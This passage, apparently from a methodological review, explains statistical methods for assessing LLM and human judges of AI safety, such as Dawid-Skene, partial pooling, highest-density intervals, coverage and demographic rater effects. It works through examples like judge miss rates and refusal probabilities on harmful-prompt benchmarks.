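On PKU-SAFER, Dawid-Skene was 15 points worse than a majority vote and not much better than chance. This would happen if its hidden class tracked the judges' shared bias instead of safety, though other explanations are possible. CARE-Tensor avoided the collapse, but so did MACE, which does not model confounders.

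CARE-SVD was the best method on CivilComments but slightly worse than a majority vote on PKU-SAFER. An analyst without reference labels would have had trouble knowing which version of CARE to trust. What CARE-Tensor's confounder on PKU-SAFER represents is also unclear, since its correlation with answer length was only 0.12. The largest error reduction in the abstract, 26.8 percent, compares CARE with a majority vote on a dataset of numerical scores. Compared with averaging the same scores, the reduction was about 9 percent.

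### Signals that a verdict is wrong

A developer who can't correct a shared error might still want to know which verdicts to send to a human. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* combines three warning signs into a risk score for each item:

- The panel's average probability, as predicted by the fitted model, is close to 50 percent.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their probabilities differ from what the other judges' answers predict.
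- The probabilities change when the researchers swap the order of the answers or alter the grading instructions.

The researchers tested the score on five benchmarks, none of them specifically about safety. Averaged across the benchmarks, the panels' majority votes were wrong 27 percent of the time. Among the half of items with the lowest risk scores, 14.7 percent were still wrong, compared with 17.4 percent when the researchers ranked items only by the uncertainty in the panel's average probability. The extra signals therefore reduced errors somewhat among the verdicts that seemed most reliable.

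If every judge confidently makes the same mistake, the average probability is far from 50 percent and no judge stands out, so the first two signals can both be low. The third signal may still reveal the error. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, every judge chose the wrong answer and the first two signals were unremarkable. But swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' probabilities by an unusually large amount, which gave the item a very high risk score.

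Among items where at least 80 percent of judges agreed, the score also ranked errors better than the simpler methods did. It can do this only when a shared error is detectable in the judges' outputs, for example because their preferences change with the order of the answers. If the judges had preferred the wrong answer just as firmly in either position, their outputs would have looked the same as for an easy item. The paper therefore warns that a low risk score does not guarantee correctness.

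### What verdicts alone can establish

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, ask what an analyst can prove about the ranking of AI systems by true answer quality without any reference labels. For two-level labels such as safe and unsafe, one judge is enough if it beats chance and has the same error rates for every system. The flag-rate formula shows that such a judge flags more answers from systems with higher unsafe rates. For a judge with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, systems with unsafe rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent have flag rates of 13.5, 17 and 24 percent. A much worse judge that still beats chance would give flag rates closer together but in the same order.

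This result identifies the ranking but not the unsafe rates, and it depends on the judge treating every system alike. Suppose system A gives unsafe answers 20 percent of the time and system B 15 percent. If A's apologetic style lowers the judge's sensitivity to 50 percent for A only, the flag rates are 18 percent for A and 20.5 percent for B, so B looks worse even though it is safer. If each judge may treat its own answers differently but treats all other systems alike, the ranking is still identifiable with at least two judges and four systems.

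With three or more score levels, scores from even a perfectly consistent judge may not show which of two systems has the higher true average. Suppose system A receives scores of 1, 2 and 3 on 40, 20 and 40 percent of its answers, and system B on 30, 50 and 20 percent. If the judge is always right, A's average is 2.0 and B's is 1.9. But the judge might give a 1 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2 and score all other answers correctly. The true averages would then be 2.1 for A and 2.15 for B, which reverses the ranking. Both explanations predict the same scores, so collecting more scores from this judge would not show which is correct.

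Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of judges when the only data are how often each judge gives each score to each system. A Dawid-Skene model can often do better because it also uses how the judges agree on individual items, but using that information requires assuming that the judges' errors are independent.

Their Bayesian model expresses the remaining doubt through two priors. One concerns how well judges distinguish neighbouring scores. The other concerns how consistently they treat different systems, and it lets the score distribution that judge j perceives for system k depart from the true one:

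perceived distribution = (1 − W_k × R_j) × true distribution + W_k × R_j × Z_k

Z_k is the direction of the distortion for system k, W_k is how prone that system is to distortion, and R_j is how prone judge j is. A setting called omega controls their expected size. When omega is 0, there is no distortion. At 1, distortion makes up about half of what a judge perceives, and at 8 about 90 percent. Because Z_k is the same for every judge, the model allows for a panel whose judges all misjudge a system in the same direction.

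The researchers recommend varying these settings to see whether the ranking changes. When they raised omega from 0 to 8, the rankings on three of five benchmarks hardly changed, and their correlations with the original rankings stayed above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The systems on Omni-MATH had similar score distributions, so small changes in the assumed error rates could reorder them.

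The model averages over both settings instead of fixing them, which gives a single set of intervals. Vossler and colleagues then counted how often the 95 percent intervals contained a system's true rank. They compared them mainly with bootstrap intervals, which account for the limited number of questions but treat the judges' scores as correct. Coverage rose from 56 percent with the bootstrap to 89 percent with the model on the science questions in GPQA, from 47 to 100 percent on MMLU Pro, from 37 to 74 percent on Omni-MATH, and from 73 to 92 percent on the text summaries in SummEval. Both methods reached 100 percent on the conversations in MTBench.

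The improvement came from wider intervals, and the rankings were only slightly more accurate on average. Coverage on Omni-MATH was 74 percent, well short of 95 percent. A prior can represent doubt about a shared error, but the interval will be wide enough only if the prior allows for errors as large as the real ones.

### How partial pooling treats a shared error

Partial pooling cannot detect an error that all the judges share, because it relies on differences between them. Suppose 20 percent of items are unsafe, but five LLM judges share a blind spot and flag 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 percent. The estimated population mean is about 10 percent, and tau is small because the judges are so similar. Pooling removes some of the random noise around 10 percent but does not reduce the 10-point error. The result may look more trustworthy because the judges' estimates are closer together.

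Pooling can also weaken the evidence from a judge who doesn't share the error. Suppose the population mean is a flag rate of 10 percent, weighted as 100 items, and a sixth judge correctly flags 20 items in 100. The formula from the second section estimates this judge's rate as (10 + 20) / (100 + 100), or 15 percent, which is halfway between the judge's correct rate and the panel's mistaken one. A sixth judge who is a human expert or comes from a different model family should therefore have a separate population mean.

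Partial pooling becomes useful again once reference labels reveal an error that judges share. Suppose humans identify several hundred unsafe items, and the LLM judges that have labelled them catch about 60 percent. If the model gives the population mean the weight of 20 items, a new judge that has caught four of only five unsafe items gets an estimated sensitivity of 64 percent instead of the raw 80 percent. This works only for weaknesses that the reference items reveal. If they contain no examples of an unfamiliar attack, the population mean will overestimate every judge's sensitivity to that attack.

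## Highest-density intervals for judge estimates

A fitted model usually produces thousands of posterior draws for each judge, which a report summarizes as a range. The 95 percent highest-density interval (HDI) holds 95 percent of the posterior probability, and every value inside it has a higher density than any value outside. If the posterior has one peak, the HDI is also the shortest interval that holds 95 percent. The equal-tailed interval, which the first section used, leaves 2.5 percent of the probability on each side.

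These intervals coincide when the posterior is symmetric and has one peak. But posteriors for judges are often lopsided, because a good judge's error rates lie close to zero and tau can't be negative.

Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, describe the most direct way to compute an HDI. With 4,000 draws, it works as follows:

1. Sort the draws from lowest to highest.
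2. Measure the width of every run of 3,800 consecutive draws. There are 201 of them.
3. Report the two ends of the narrowest run.

The equal-tailed interval simply runs from about the 100th sorted draw to the 3,900th.

Suppose a judge catches all 20 unsafe items in a reference set. With a uniform prior, the posterior for its miss rate (1 minus sensitivity) is Beta(1, 21), whose density is highest at zero and falls steadily. The 95% HDI runs from 0 to 0.133. The 95% equal-tailed interval runs from 0.001 to 0.161, so it excludes zero, the most probable value, but includes values near 0.16, where the density is less than a thirtieth of its peak. A reader of the equal-tailed interval might conclude that the judge must miss some unsafe items, even though it caught all 20.

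An equal-tailed interval for tau has the same problem, because it always starts above zero even if the judges might all be alike. In Liu and colleagues' example, a study of eight schools, the posterior for the between-school standard deviation peaks at zero, and the equal-tailed interval cuts off that peak. The narrowest run of draws also stops just above zero because every draw is positive, so Liu and colleagues add an artificial draw at zero before computing the HDI.

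Partial pooling can make the choice of interval less important. Suppose the population prior has a mean sensitivity of 80 percent and carries the weight of 20 items, so the prior on the miss rate is Beta(4, 16). The same perfect record then produces a posterior of Beta(4, 36), which peaks at 8 percent. The HDI runs from 2 to 19 percent and the equal-tailed interval from 3 to 21 percent. Both exclude zero, but only because this prior has zero density at a miss rate of zero.

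### Scale, simulation noise and second peaks

An HDI depends on the scale on which the analyst computes it. The regression models in the third section work in logits, so an analyst might compute the HDI of a judge's logit and convert its ends into rates. For the judge with no misses in 20, this gives a third answer:

| Method | 95 percent interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| HDI of the miss rate | 0 to 0.133 |
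| Equal-tailed interval | 0.001 to 0.161 |
| HDI of the logit, converted to a rate | 0.002 to 0.199 |

All three intervals hold 95 percent of the posterior probability. The logit scale stretches the region near zero, which spreads the probability there more thinly and moves the peak to a miss rate of 0.045. The equal-tailed interval is the same on both scales because the conversion keeps the draws in order. To get the HDI of a rate, the analyst should convert every draw to a rate before finding the narrowest interval that holds 95 percent of them.

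The ends of a simulated HDI are also noisier. When the peak lies inside the interval, both ends of the true HDI have the same density, so shifting the interval slightly while keeping its probability fixed hardly changes its width, and chance largely determines which run of draws is narrowest. Picking the narrowest run also tends to produce an interval that is too short, as Liu and colleagues found in simulations with 500 draws. They reduce both problems by averaging neighbouring draws. For a normal posterior, their method gave a better interval from 300 draws than picking the narrowest run gave from 500. If the model runs quickly, doubling the number of draws may be easier.

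A posterior with two peaks may need two ranges. In the fourth section, label switching could give judge C one peak at a sensitivity of 90 percent and another at 20 percent. A single interval around both would include 50 percent, even though that value is improbable. *Searching for Narrow Emission Lines in X-ray Spectra* (2008) describes a method that allows separate ranges. It divides the possible values into bins, starts with the most probable bin, and adds others in order of probability until their combined probability reaches the required level. For judge C, two separate ranges would mainly be a sign that the analyst needs to fix the labels.

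Liu and colleagues prefer HDIs for lopsided posteriors and suspect that equal-tailed intervals became standard partly because they were easier to compute. I would use an HDI for a miss rate or a tau that may be near zero. An equal-tailed interval is better for stating an upper limit, since the probability of exceeding it is always 2.5 percent. The probability above an HDI varies with the posterior, and is 5 percent for Beta(1, 21) and about 4 percent for Beta(4, 36).

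### This judge, the average judge and a new judge

An interval can describe one particular judge, the average of the population, or a judge who hasn't labelled anything yet. Take a panel of 100 judges from the Beta(8, 32) population in the second section, each with 100 comparable items. The 95 percent intervals for the flag rate are roughly:

- **This judge:** 33 to 50 percent, for a judge who flagged 50 of 100 items
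- **The average judge:** 19 to 21 percent
- **A new judge:** 8 to 32 percent

With 10,000 judges, the interval for the average would shrink to a fraction of a percentage point. The interval for a new judge would still run from about 8 to 32 percent, because individual judges would differ as much as before. A developer who plans to hire another judge needs this wider interval. With a small panel, it should be wider still, because the population parameters are uncertain. Full Bayes accounts for that uncertainty by simulating a new judge from each posterior draw of those parameters.

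The average judge's flag rate can also differ from the flag rate across all verdicts. Luettgau and colleagues show a similar difference with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered about 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Its average over all the questions is about 78 percent because most of them tested reasoning. Their hierarchical model estimated overall performance midway between the two domains, with a much wider interval. Similarly, a raw flag rate can mostly reflect the rater who gave the most verdicts.

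### Why overlapping intervals do not show agreement

Suppose the strictness parameters of two judges have independent normal posteriors with means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1. Their 95 percent intervals run from −1.96 to 1.96 and from 1.04 to 4.96, so they overlap. The difference has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41, so its 95 percent interval runs from 0.23 to 5.77. The probability that the second judge is stricter is 98 percent.

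The overlap is misleading because the judges would be equally strict only if one judge's strictness were well above its posterior mean and the other's well below. The separate intervals stop overlapping when the means are 3.92 posterior standard deviations apart, but the interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 2.77 apart. Requiring no overlap is equivalent to requiring a 99.4 percent interval for the difference to exclude zero.

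In a hierarchical model, the judges' posteriors are usually correlated because they depend on the same items and population parameters. This is another reason to calculate the difference within each draw, as in the third section. If the two posteriors above had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference would narrow to [1.04, 4.96].

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, advise against declaring a winner between two language models when their intervals overlap. This rule prevents many false claims, but it would declare no winner in the example above. The paper's own formula for comparing two models divides the difference between the means by the standard deviation of that difference. In the example, this gives 3 / 1.41 = 2.12, which corresponds to a 98 percent probability that the ranking is correct, even though the intervals overlap.

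Luettgau and colleagues go further and use overlap as evidence of equality. They conclude that two models differ if their HDIs don't overlap, and that the models perform equivalently if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. They treat partial overlap as inconclusive.

That last conclusion doesn't follow, because an interval can be wide enough to contain another just for lack of data. Suppose one judge flags 5 of 10 items and another flags 300 of 1,000. With uniform priors, the intervals for their flag rates run from 23 to 77 percent and from 27 to 33 percent, so the judges would count as equivalent under the rule. But the interval for the difference between their rates runs from about −7 to +47 percentage points. Collecting less data on the first judge would make a finding of equivalence more likely.

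### Differences too small to matter

John Kruschke's region of practical equivalence gives a better test. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses a range of differences around zero that are too small to matter. If the whole credible interval for the difference lies inside this range, the judges are equivalent for practical purposes. If the whole interval lies outside, the difference is large enough to matter. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

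Dubois and colleagues suggest a region of ±0.18 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a common convention of ±0.1 for standardised effects. A difference of 0.18 raises a 50 percent flag rate to 54.5 percent, but a 2 percent flag rate to only 2.4 percent. A developer who cares about the number of extra flags should therefore set the region in percentage points.

Dubois and colleagues also apply this region to a coefficient that equals half the difference between a human and an LLM judge. Their model codes the human as −1 and the LLM judge as +1, which puts them two units apart. A coefficient of 0.18 therefore means a difference of 0.36, enough to raise a flag rate from 50 to 59 percent. To use the region as intended, an analyst should apply it to the full difference.

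Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. Suppose two judges label separate random sets of items and both flag exactly 20 percent. Each judge must label about 490 items for the interval to fit within ±5 percentage points, and about 3,100 for ±2 points. Having both judges label the same items can reduce these numbers.

### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Luettgau and colleagues argue that evaluators should take account of uncertainty when deciding whether to worry about a system. Suppose the danger threshold is 25 percent correct answers on some benchmark. A score of 75 percent is clearly above it, but a rule based only on the score would treat 24.9 percent as harmless and 25.1 percent as dangerous, even though the results are almost identical.

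With 1,000 questions and a uniform prior, 249 correct answers give a 48 percent probability that the system's true rate exceeds 25 percent. Two more correct answers should change this probability only slightly, and they raise it to 54 percent.

A developer must still decide what probability of danger is high enough to act on, and should base that decision on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the developer should act whenever the probability exceeds 10 percent. Checking whether the HDI includes 25 percent would only move the sharp boundary to the end of the interval, since one interval might end at 24.9 percent and another at 25.1.

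The same calculation applies to a judge's miss rate. For the judge with no misses in 20 unsafe items, the posterior probability of a miss rate above 10 percent is 0.9²¹, or 11 percent. To bring that probability below 5 percent, the judge would have to catch 28 of 28 unsafe items.

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, apply a threshold to individual prompts. They gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark. When the model always chose the most probable next word, it refused 98 of them. But users normally get randomly sampled answers, so they also sampled 50 answers to each prompt and estimated each prompt's probability of refusal.

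The most probable number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95 percent was 94, four fewer than the single-answer test suggested. At least one prompt had a very low refusal probability. Developers who rely on one answer per prompt can miss differences in refusal probability, because a prompt that the model refuses 60 percent of the time may look the same as one it refuses 99 percent of the time.

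The number of samples matters a great deal. Under the study's Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, ten refusals in ten answers give only a 69 percent probability that the refusal probability exceeds 95 percent, while fifty in fifty give 98 percent. Longjohn and colleagues don't pool the prompts.

They also assume that the judge labels every refusal correctly. If the judge mistook 6 percent of refusals for compliance, a prompt that GPT-4o mini always refused would seem to have a 94 percent refusal rate, just below the threshold. Counting such prompts reliably would require modeling both the judge's errors and the randomness in the answers.

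### How often the intervals contain the truth

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared the coverage of Bayesian intervals with that of the textbook interval in 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 questions. The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem and is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

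Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. With small samples it can also extend below 0 or above 1, or have zero width. For the judge that catches all 20 unsafe items, the estimated standard error is zero, so the textbook interval for the miss rate runs from 0 to 0, which would imply that 20 items are enough to establish that the judge never misses.

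Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage, and so did the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula for proportions. Similarly, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the textbook interval's coverage could fall to about 60 percent for high proportions in samples below 50, while the Wilson interval performed well. The textbook interval is therefore a poor choice for a good judge's sensitivity, which is high and often has to be estimated from the few unsafe items in a safety dataset. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the toolkit evalstats, also favours the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data.

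The advantage of a Bayesian model was greater when the questions came in groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with several related questions per task and estimated overall accuracy. Of the methods they tested, only a Bayesian model that let accuracy vary between tasks produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. A standard correction for grouped data failed in small samples. Verdicts are also grouped by judge, so an analyst who wants an interval for the average judge needs a similar model.

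The Bayesian intervals did well partly because, in their main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform prior that their Bayesian analysis used. This guarantees 95 percent coverage on average when the calculation is exact. Their further tests, which drew the true accuracies from other distributions, are more informative. For a single model and independent questions, the mismatch with the prior generally made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but this effect disappeared fairly quickly as the samples grew.

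An interval can have good coverage on average but poor coverage for some true values, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out. If a judge's true miss rate is zero, it will catch all 20 unsafe items in every experiment. The HDI from 0 to 0.133 will then always contain the true rate, while the equal-tailed interval from 0.001 to 0.161 never will. Averaged over a uniform prior, both still have 95 percent coverage. Some non-Bayesian methods offer a stronger guarantee. For benchmarks with repeated runs of each item, the intervals in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) have at least the stated coverage whatever the individual items' success rates.

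### What a 95 percent interval promises

If the prior and the model are right, a 95 percent credible interval contains the quantity with 95 percent probability given the data. For a partially pooled panel, this means that about 95 percent of the intervals for judges from the assumed population should contain those judges' true rates, but 95 percent coverage isn't guaranteed for every unusual judge.

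Suppose a judge in the Beta(8, 32) population has a true flag rate of 50 percent. If this judge flags 5 of 10 items, the HDI runs from 14 to 38 percent. Even if the judge flagged all ten, the upper end would be just below 50 percent, so no result from ten items could give an interval that contains the true rate. The average coverage can still be 95 percent because few judges in that population are this strict.

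If the model is wrong, a 95 percent HDI may not have a 95 percent chance of containing the true value. For example, using HDIs would not have fixed the binomial model in the previous section, which wrongly treated repeated LLM verdicts as independent.

More data can narrow an interval without correcting it if the reference items differ from those in real use. Suppose that all 20 unsafe items in the reference set were blatant, but half of the unsafe outputs in real use are subtle and the judge misses 40 percent of the subtle ones. Its true miss rate in use is 20 percent, above the HDI's upper end of 13.3 percent. If the judge caught another 80 blatant items, the upper end would fall to 2.9 percent, but the true miss rate would stay at 20 percent.

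## Human raters from different demographic groups

If raters' ages, genders or races predict how strict they are, an analyst who knows these characteristics can't treat the raters as exchangeable. Homan and colleagues, who reported the lynching-tree conversation described in the first section, used hierarchical models to measure how much verdicts varied with such characteristics. They analyzed 101,286 verdicts from 252 raters on 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply.

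The team collected the verdicts in three phases. In each of the first two, 96 raters from the United States and India labelled the same 990 conversations, and only 13 raters took part in both. In the third, 104 raters in the United States labelled the 350 other conversations from the first section. Raters answered 16 to 24 questions per conversation, and any "unsure" answer made the overall verdict "unsure" unless another answer was "unsafe". Experts graded the harm in 656 of the conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme.

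The researchers treated safe, unsure and unsafe as ordered scores and fitted an ordered-probit model. It works like the ordered-logistic model in the third section but uses Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, in place of the logistic curve:

P(verdict ≤ k) = Φ(c_k − φ), where φ = demographic terms + rater effect + conversation effect

The model partially pools the rater and conversation effects, but the demographic terms are ordinary regression coefficients with fixed priors. The coefficient for Indigenous women, for example, does not shrink toward an estimated population of coefficients for other combinations of race and gender. Some combinations seem to have had no data. The coefficient for South Asian raters in phase 2 is 0, with an interval from −3.3 to 3.2, which probably reflects only the prior.

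In the additive version of the model, each characteristic has the same effect regardless of the rater's other characteristics. The intersectional version lets the effect of race vary with gender, age, education and phase.

### Differences between the groups

Homan and colleagues present their estimates as odds ratios, but these are exponentiated probit coefficients. The table below converts them back to the latent scale, where the random variation in a single verdict has a standard deviation of 1. The estimates come from the additive model of all three phases. The last column gives the chance that a rater calls a conversation unsafe when an otherwise similar White rater would do so 10 percent of the time.

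| Group | Raters | Difference from White raters (95 percent interval) | Chance of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 46 | 1.12 (0.78 to 1.48) | 44% |
| Indigenous | 10 | 0.82 (0.21 to 1.44) | 32% |
| Latine | 36 | 0.25 (−0.12 to 0.62) | 15% |
| Black | 30 | 0.13 (−0.24 to 0.53) | 12% |
| East Asian | 24 | −0.64 (−1.01 to −0.27) | 3% |

Homan and colleagues conclude that ratings do not clearly vary by race alone. They base this on the intersectional model, where the coefficient for South Asian raters is 0.24 (−0.20 to 0.69). But that coefficient applies only to South Asian raters in the reference categories (college-educated men in phase 1), so it can be close to zero even if South Asian raters are much stricter on average.

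Women were slightly stricter than men in the additive model, by 0.22 (−0.02 to 0.46). In the intersectional model, this gap seems to depend on race. White women were 0.24 stricter than White men, while East Asian women were about 0.52 more lenient than East Asian men. The difference between these two gaps is −0.77 (−1.46 to −0.08). Women seemed to be stricter than men by a wider margin among South Asian raters than among White raters, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

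Homan and colleagues write that East Asian women are 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. This figure uses only the −0.77 coefficient, but the comparison also needs the coefficients for race, gender and phase. Adding the median coefficients for phase 1 gives a chance of about 2 percent for an East Asian woman and 9 percent for a White man, a larger difference than the one reported. But in phase 3, the same calculation gives 17 percent for the woman and 16 percent for the man. The published tables don't give enough information to calculate an interval for these sums, but the reported figure clearly can't describe all three phases.

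The paper contradicts itself on age. It says in one place that older raters gave fewer safe ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to answer "unsafe". The coefficients support the second statement. Among White raters, the oldest group (Generation X and older) scored 0.61 lower on the latent scale than Generation Z (−0.85 to −0.37). For college-educated White men in phase 1, the corresponding chance of an unsafe verdict is 6 percent in the oldest group and 17 percent in the youngest.

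The largest interaction involved phase. The predicted chance that a South Asian rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 11 percent in phase 1 to 63 percent in phase 3, while the chance for a White rater rose only from 7 to 13 percent. Phase 3 contained more conversations that experts considered unsafe, so Homan and colleagues suggested that raters of colour might be more sensitive to severe content. But phase 3 also used different raters, all in the United States, and the model has no term for country.

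To test the idea, the researchers replaced phase with the experts' harm grades. The slope relating harm to unsafe ratings was only slightly steeper for South Asian raters than for White raters, by 0.09 (−0.04 to 0.22), so severity probably explains little of the jump. Only Indigenous raters had a clearly steeper slope than White raters, by 0.23 (0.03 to 0.43). Their predicted chance of an unsafe verdict rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rose by 11 percentage points.

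Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less were "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White raters to call content unsafe. On the latent scale, the interval for this interaction between race and education runs from −0.23 to 2.75, which includes zero. The study had only ten Indigenous raters, so dividing them by education leaves very few in each group.

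### How much the demographic terms explain

The model with harm grades has 56 interactions between race and other variables. Even if none of them were real, about three of the 95 percent intervals would exclude zero by chance, and exactly three do. In the intersectional model of all the data, only one of the 35 interactions between race and gender, age or education has an interval that excludes zero. Some of these effects may still be real, but the intervals provide little evidence for a general pattern of demographic interactions.

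Individual raters differed much more clearly. The published standard deviations also seem to be exponentiated, since the same tables list a correlation of 1.013, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives a between-rater standard deviation (tau) of 0.81 after accounting for demographics. Among White men with a college education in phase 1, the average rater calls an average conversation unsafe 9 percent of the time. A rater one standard deviation stricter would do so 29 percent of the time, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient would do so 1.5 percent of the time.

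This spread also makes the interval for age look too narrow. Even if all 48 White raters were split equally between the oldest and youngest groups, a tau of 0.81 would give an interval of about ±0.46 for the difference between them, roughly twice as wide as the published one. The age counts add up to 254 for 252 raters, so a few people may appear in two age groups, and this could make the comparison seem more precise than it is.

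Homan and colleagues compare models by expected log predictive density, which is the sum of the log probabilities that a model gives to the verdicts in a leave-one-out comparison. Higher values are better:

| Model | All verdicts | Verdicts with harm grades |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and conversation effects only | −56,412 | −35,303 |
| Additive demographic terms | −47,374 | −26,554 |
| Additive terms, with a separate response to harm for each rater | not fitted | −26,514 |
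| Interactions with race | −47,349 | −26,548 |
| Interactions with race, with a separate response to harm for each rater | not fitted | −26,510 |

Adding demographics appears to improve the model by about 9,000 points, but this is probably because the two models were fitted to different sets of verdicts. Forty-four raters did not report their race, and regression software normally drops incomplete rows. These raters would account for roughly 17,700 verdicts, at an average of about 400 each. The first model loses about 0.56 points per verdict, so dropping that many would improve its total by almost 10,000. A real improvement of this size would also be surprising, because the model can already estimate a rater's strictness from their other verdicts.

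Adding interactions improved the score by 25 points on all the data. Spread over roughly 85,000 verdicts, this raises the typical probability of the correct verdict by about 0.03 percent. The researchers give no standard errors for the differences, so we can't tell whether the improvement is more than noise. The standard error would be about 15 points if the per-verdict difference between the models had a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 6 points if the standard deviation were 0.02.

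In the data with harm grades, letting each rater respond differently to harm improved the additive model's score by 39 points, and then adding the racial interactions improved it by only 4 more. By these scores, individual differences in how raters respond to harm were more useful for prediction than combinations of demographic categories.

Leaving out one verdict at a time is a weak test of whether demographics improve predictions, though, because they would be most useful for predicting a new rater's verdicts. The same limitation applies to the judge populations in the third section.

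### Pooling the intersections

An analyst could estimate the interactions with partial pooling too. Leckie, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy*, explain a method usually called MAIHDA. It assigns each person to an intersection, such as young Black women without a degree, and treats the intersections as draws from a population. Applied to raters, the model would be

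φ = additive demographic terms + u_g + rater effect + conversation effect, with u_g ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here u_g is how far intersection g departs from its additive prediction, which sums the effects of its members' separate characteristics, and σ is the spread of these departures. The model shrinks the estimate for a small intersection toward this prediction. If South Asian raters and women are both stricter than average, the starting estimate for South Asian women already includes both differences. Leckie and colleagues also describe a simpler version without the additive terms, which shrinks every intersection's estimate toward the same overall mean.

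*Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* argues that shrinkage reduces false findings. When a model has a separate coefficient for each intersection, about 5 percent of the coefficients will seem significant by chance, and the risk of a false finding is greatest for small groups.

Leckie and colleagues illustrate the method with the reading scores of 5,451 German students in 40 intersections of gender, immigrant status, parental education and parental occupation. Additive differences accounted for 91 percent of the variance between intersections, and only one intersection differed from its additive prediction by a statistically significant amount. The study averaged 136 students per intersection. Eight racial categories, two genders, three age groups and two levels of education would divide the roughly 208 safety raters of known race into 96 intersections of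 about two raters each.

With groups this small, shrinkage could hide a minority view. Suppose the additive prediction for an intersection is a 20 percent chance of calling some conversation unsafe, while the group's true chance is 37 percent, a difference of 0.5 on the latent scale. If each rater has labelled many conversations, the weight on the group's own data is approximately

σ² / (σ² + tau² / n)

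where n is the number of raters. Let σ be 0.3 and tau 0.81. Even if the sampled raters represent their group perfectly, the estimate is 29 percent with ten raters and only 23 percent with two.

Using an unpooled estimate would not solve the problem. With two raters, that estimate would be 37 percent with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 78 percent, so the analyst would have little reason to believe that the group differs from its prediction. NCRM's *Multilevel models to study intersectionality* also says that the method needs large samples, especially for rare intersections. Recruiting more raters from the group would help much more than asking the same two to label more conversations. In the meantime, a report should give the group's interval and number of raters as well as its shrunken estimate.

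Bashir, of the MRC Biostatistics Unit at Cambridge, objects that shrinkage implicitly reweights the data toward a population in which all intersections are the same size, so the estimated variation between groups may not describe the real population. Bashir also argues that finding a difference between intersections does not show what caused it. For example, differences between racial groups in the safety data could partly reflect the country where raters live.

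### Disagreement as error or as information

Shrinkage can remove noise or suppress an opinion, depending partly on what the analyst thinks a verdict measures. The Dawid-Skene model treats every disagreement as rater error. Perspectivism instead treats some disagreement as information about how different people interpret the same item. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works and describes a gradual shift from predicting one label per item to predicting the answers of individual raters, groups or whole populations.

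The rater effects in Homan and colleagues' model can be interpreted as either errors or differences of opinion. Suppose an average rater has a 30 percent chance of calling a conversation unsafe. With a tau of 0.81, about 26 percent of raters would be more likely than not to call it unsafe. An analyst who considers differences in strictness to be errors could report only the 30 percent, while one who considers them opinions would also report the 26 percent.

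Raters can also disagree simply because they are inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time. A hierarchical model can separate a rater's steady tendency from this noise, but it can't determine whether the tendency is a mistake or a legitimate view.

Xu and Jurgens therefore describe pooling as both a technical and a normative choice. A single consensus label can erase a minority's view. Partial pooling toward demographic groups can preserve that view, but it can also exaggerate differences between groups and hide disagreement within them. For example, shrinking a lenient Black rater's estimate toward a stricter mean for Black raters may improve average accuracy but misrepresent that rater.

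How well demographics predict opinion also seems to vary between datasets. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected ratings of AI-generated images for 1,000 prompts, reports that demographics are a crucial proxy for different viewpoints. In *Who and What?* (2026), Maurer, Linde and Lapesa found a weaker relation in four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language. Their models include effects for annotators and items, linguistic features such as the number of slurs, and interactions between these features and annotators' characteristics.

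Maurer and colleagues had up to 5,264 coefficients to estimate, so they used a horseshoe prior, which pulls small or uncertain coefficients almost to zero but leaves large, well-supported ones nearly unchanged. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90 percent credible interval excluded zero. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic survived on its own. An earlier study of one of these datasets, POPQUORN, had found demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues suggest these may have disappeared because their model includes annotator effects. A model without annotator effects would treat 13,036 annotations from only 262 people as independent evidence.

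Some interactions remained. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In the other dataset, on hate speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Averaging over all annotators could hide these age effects because they are in opposite directions.

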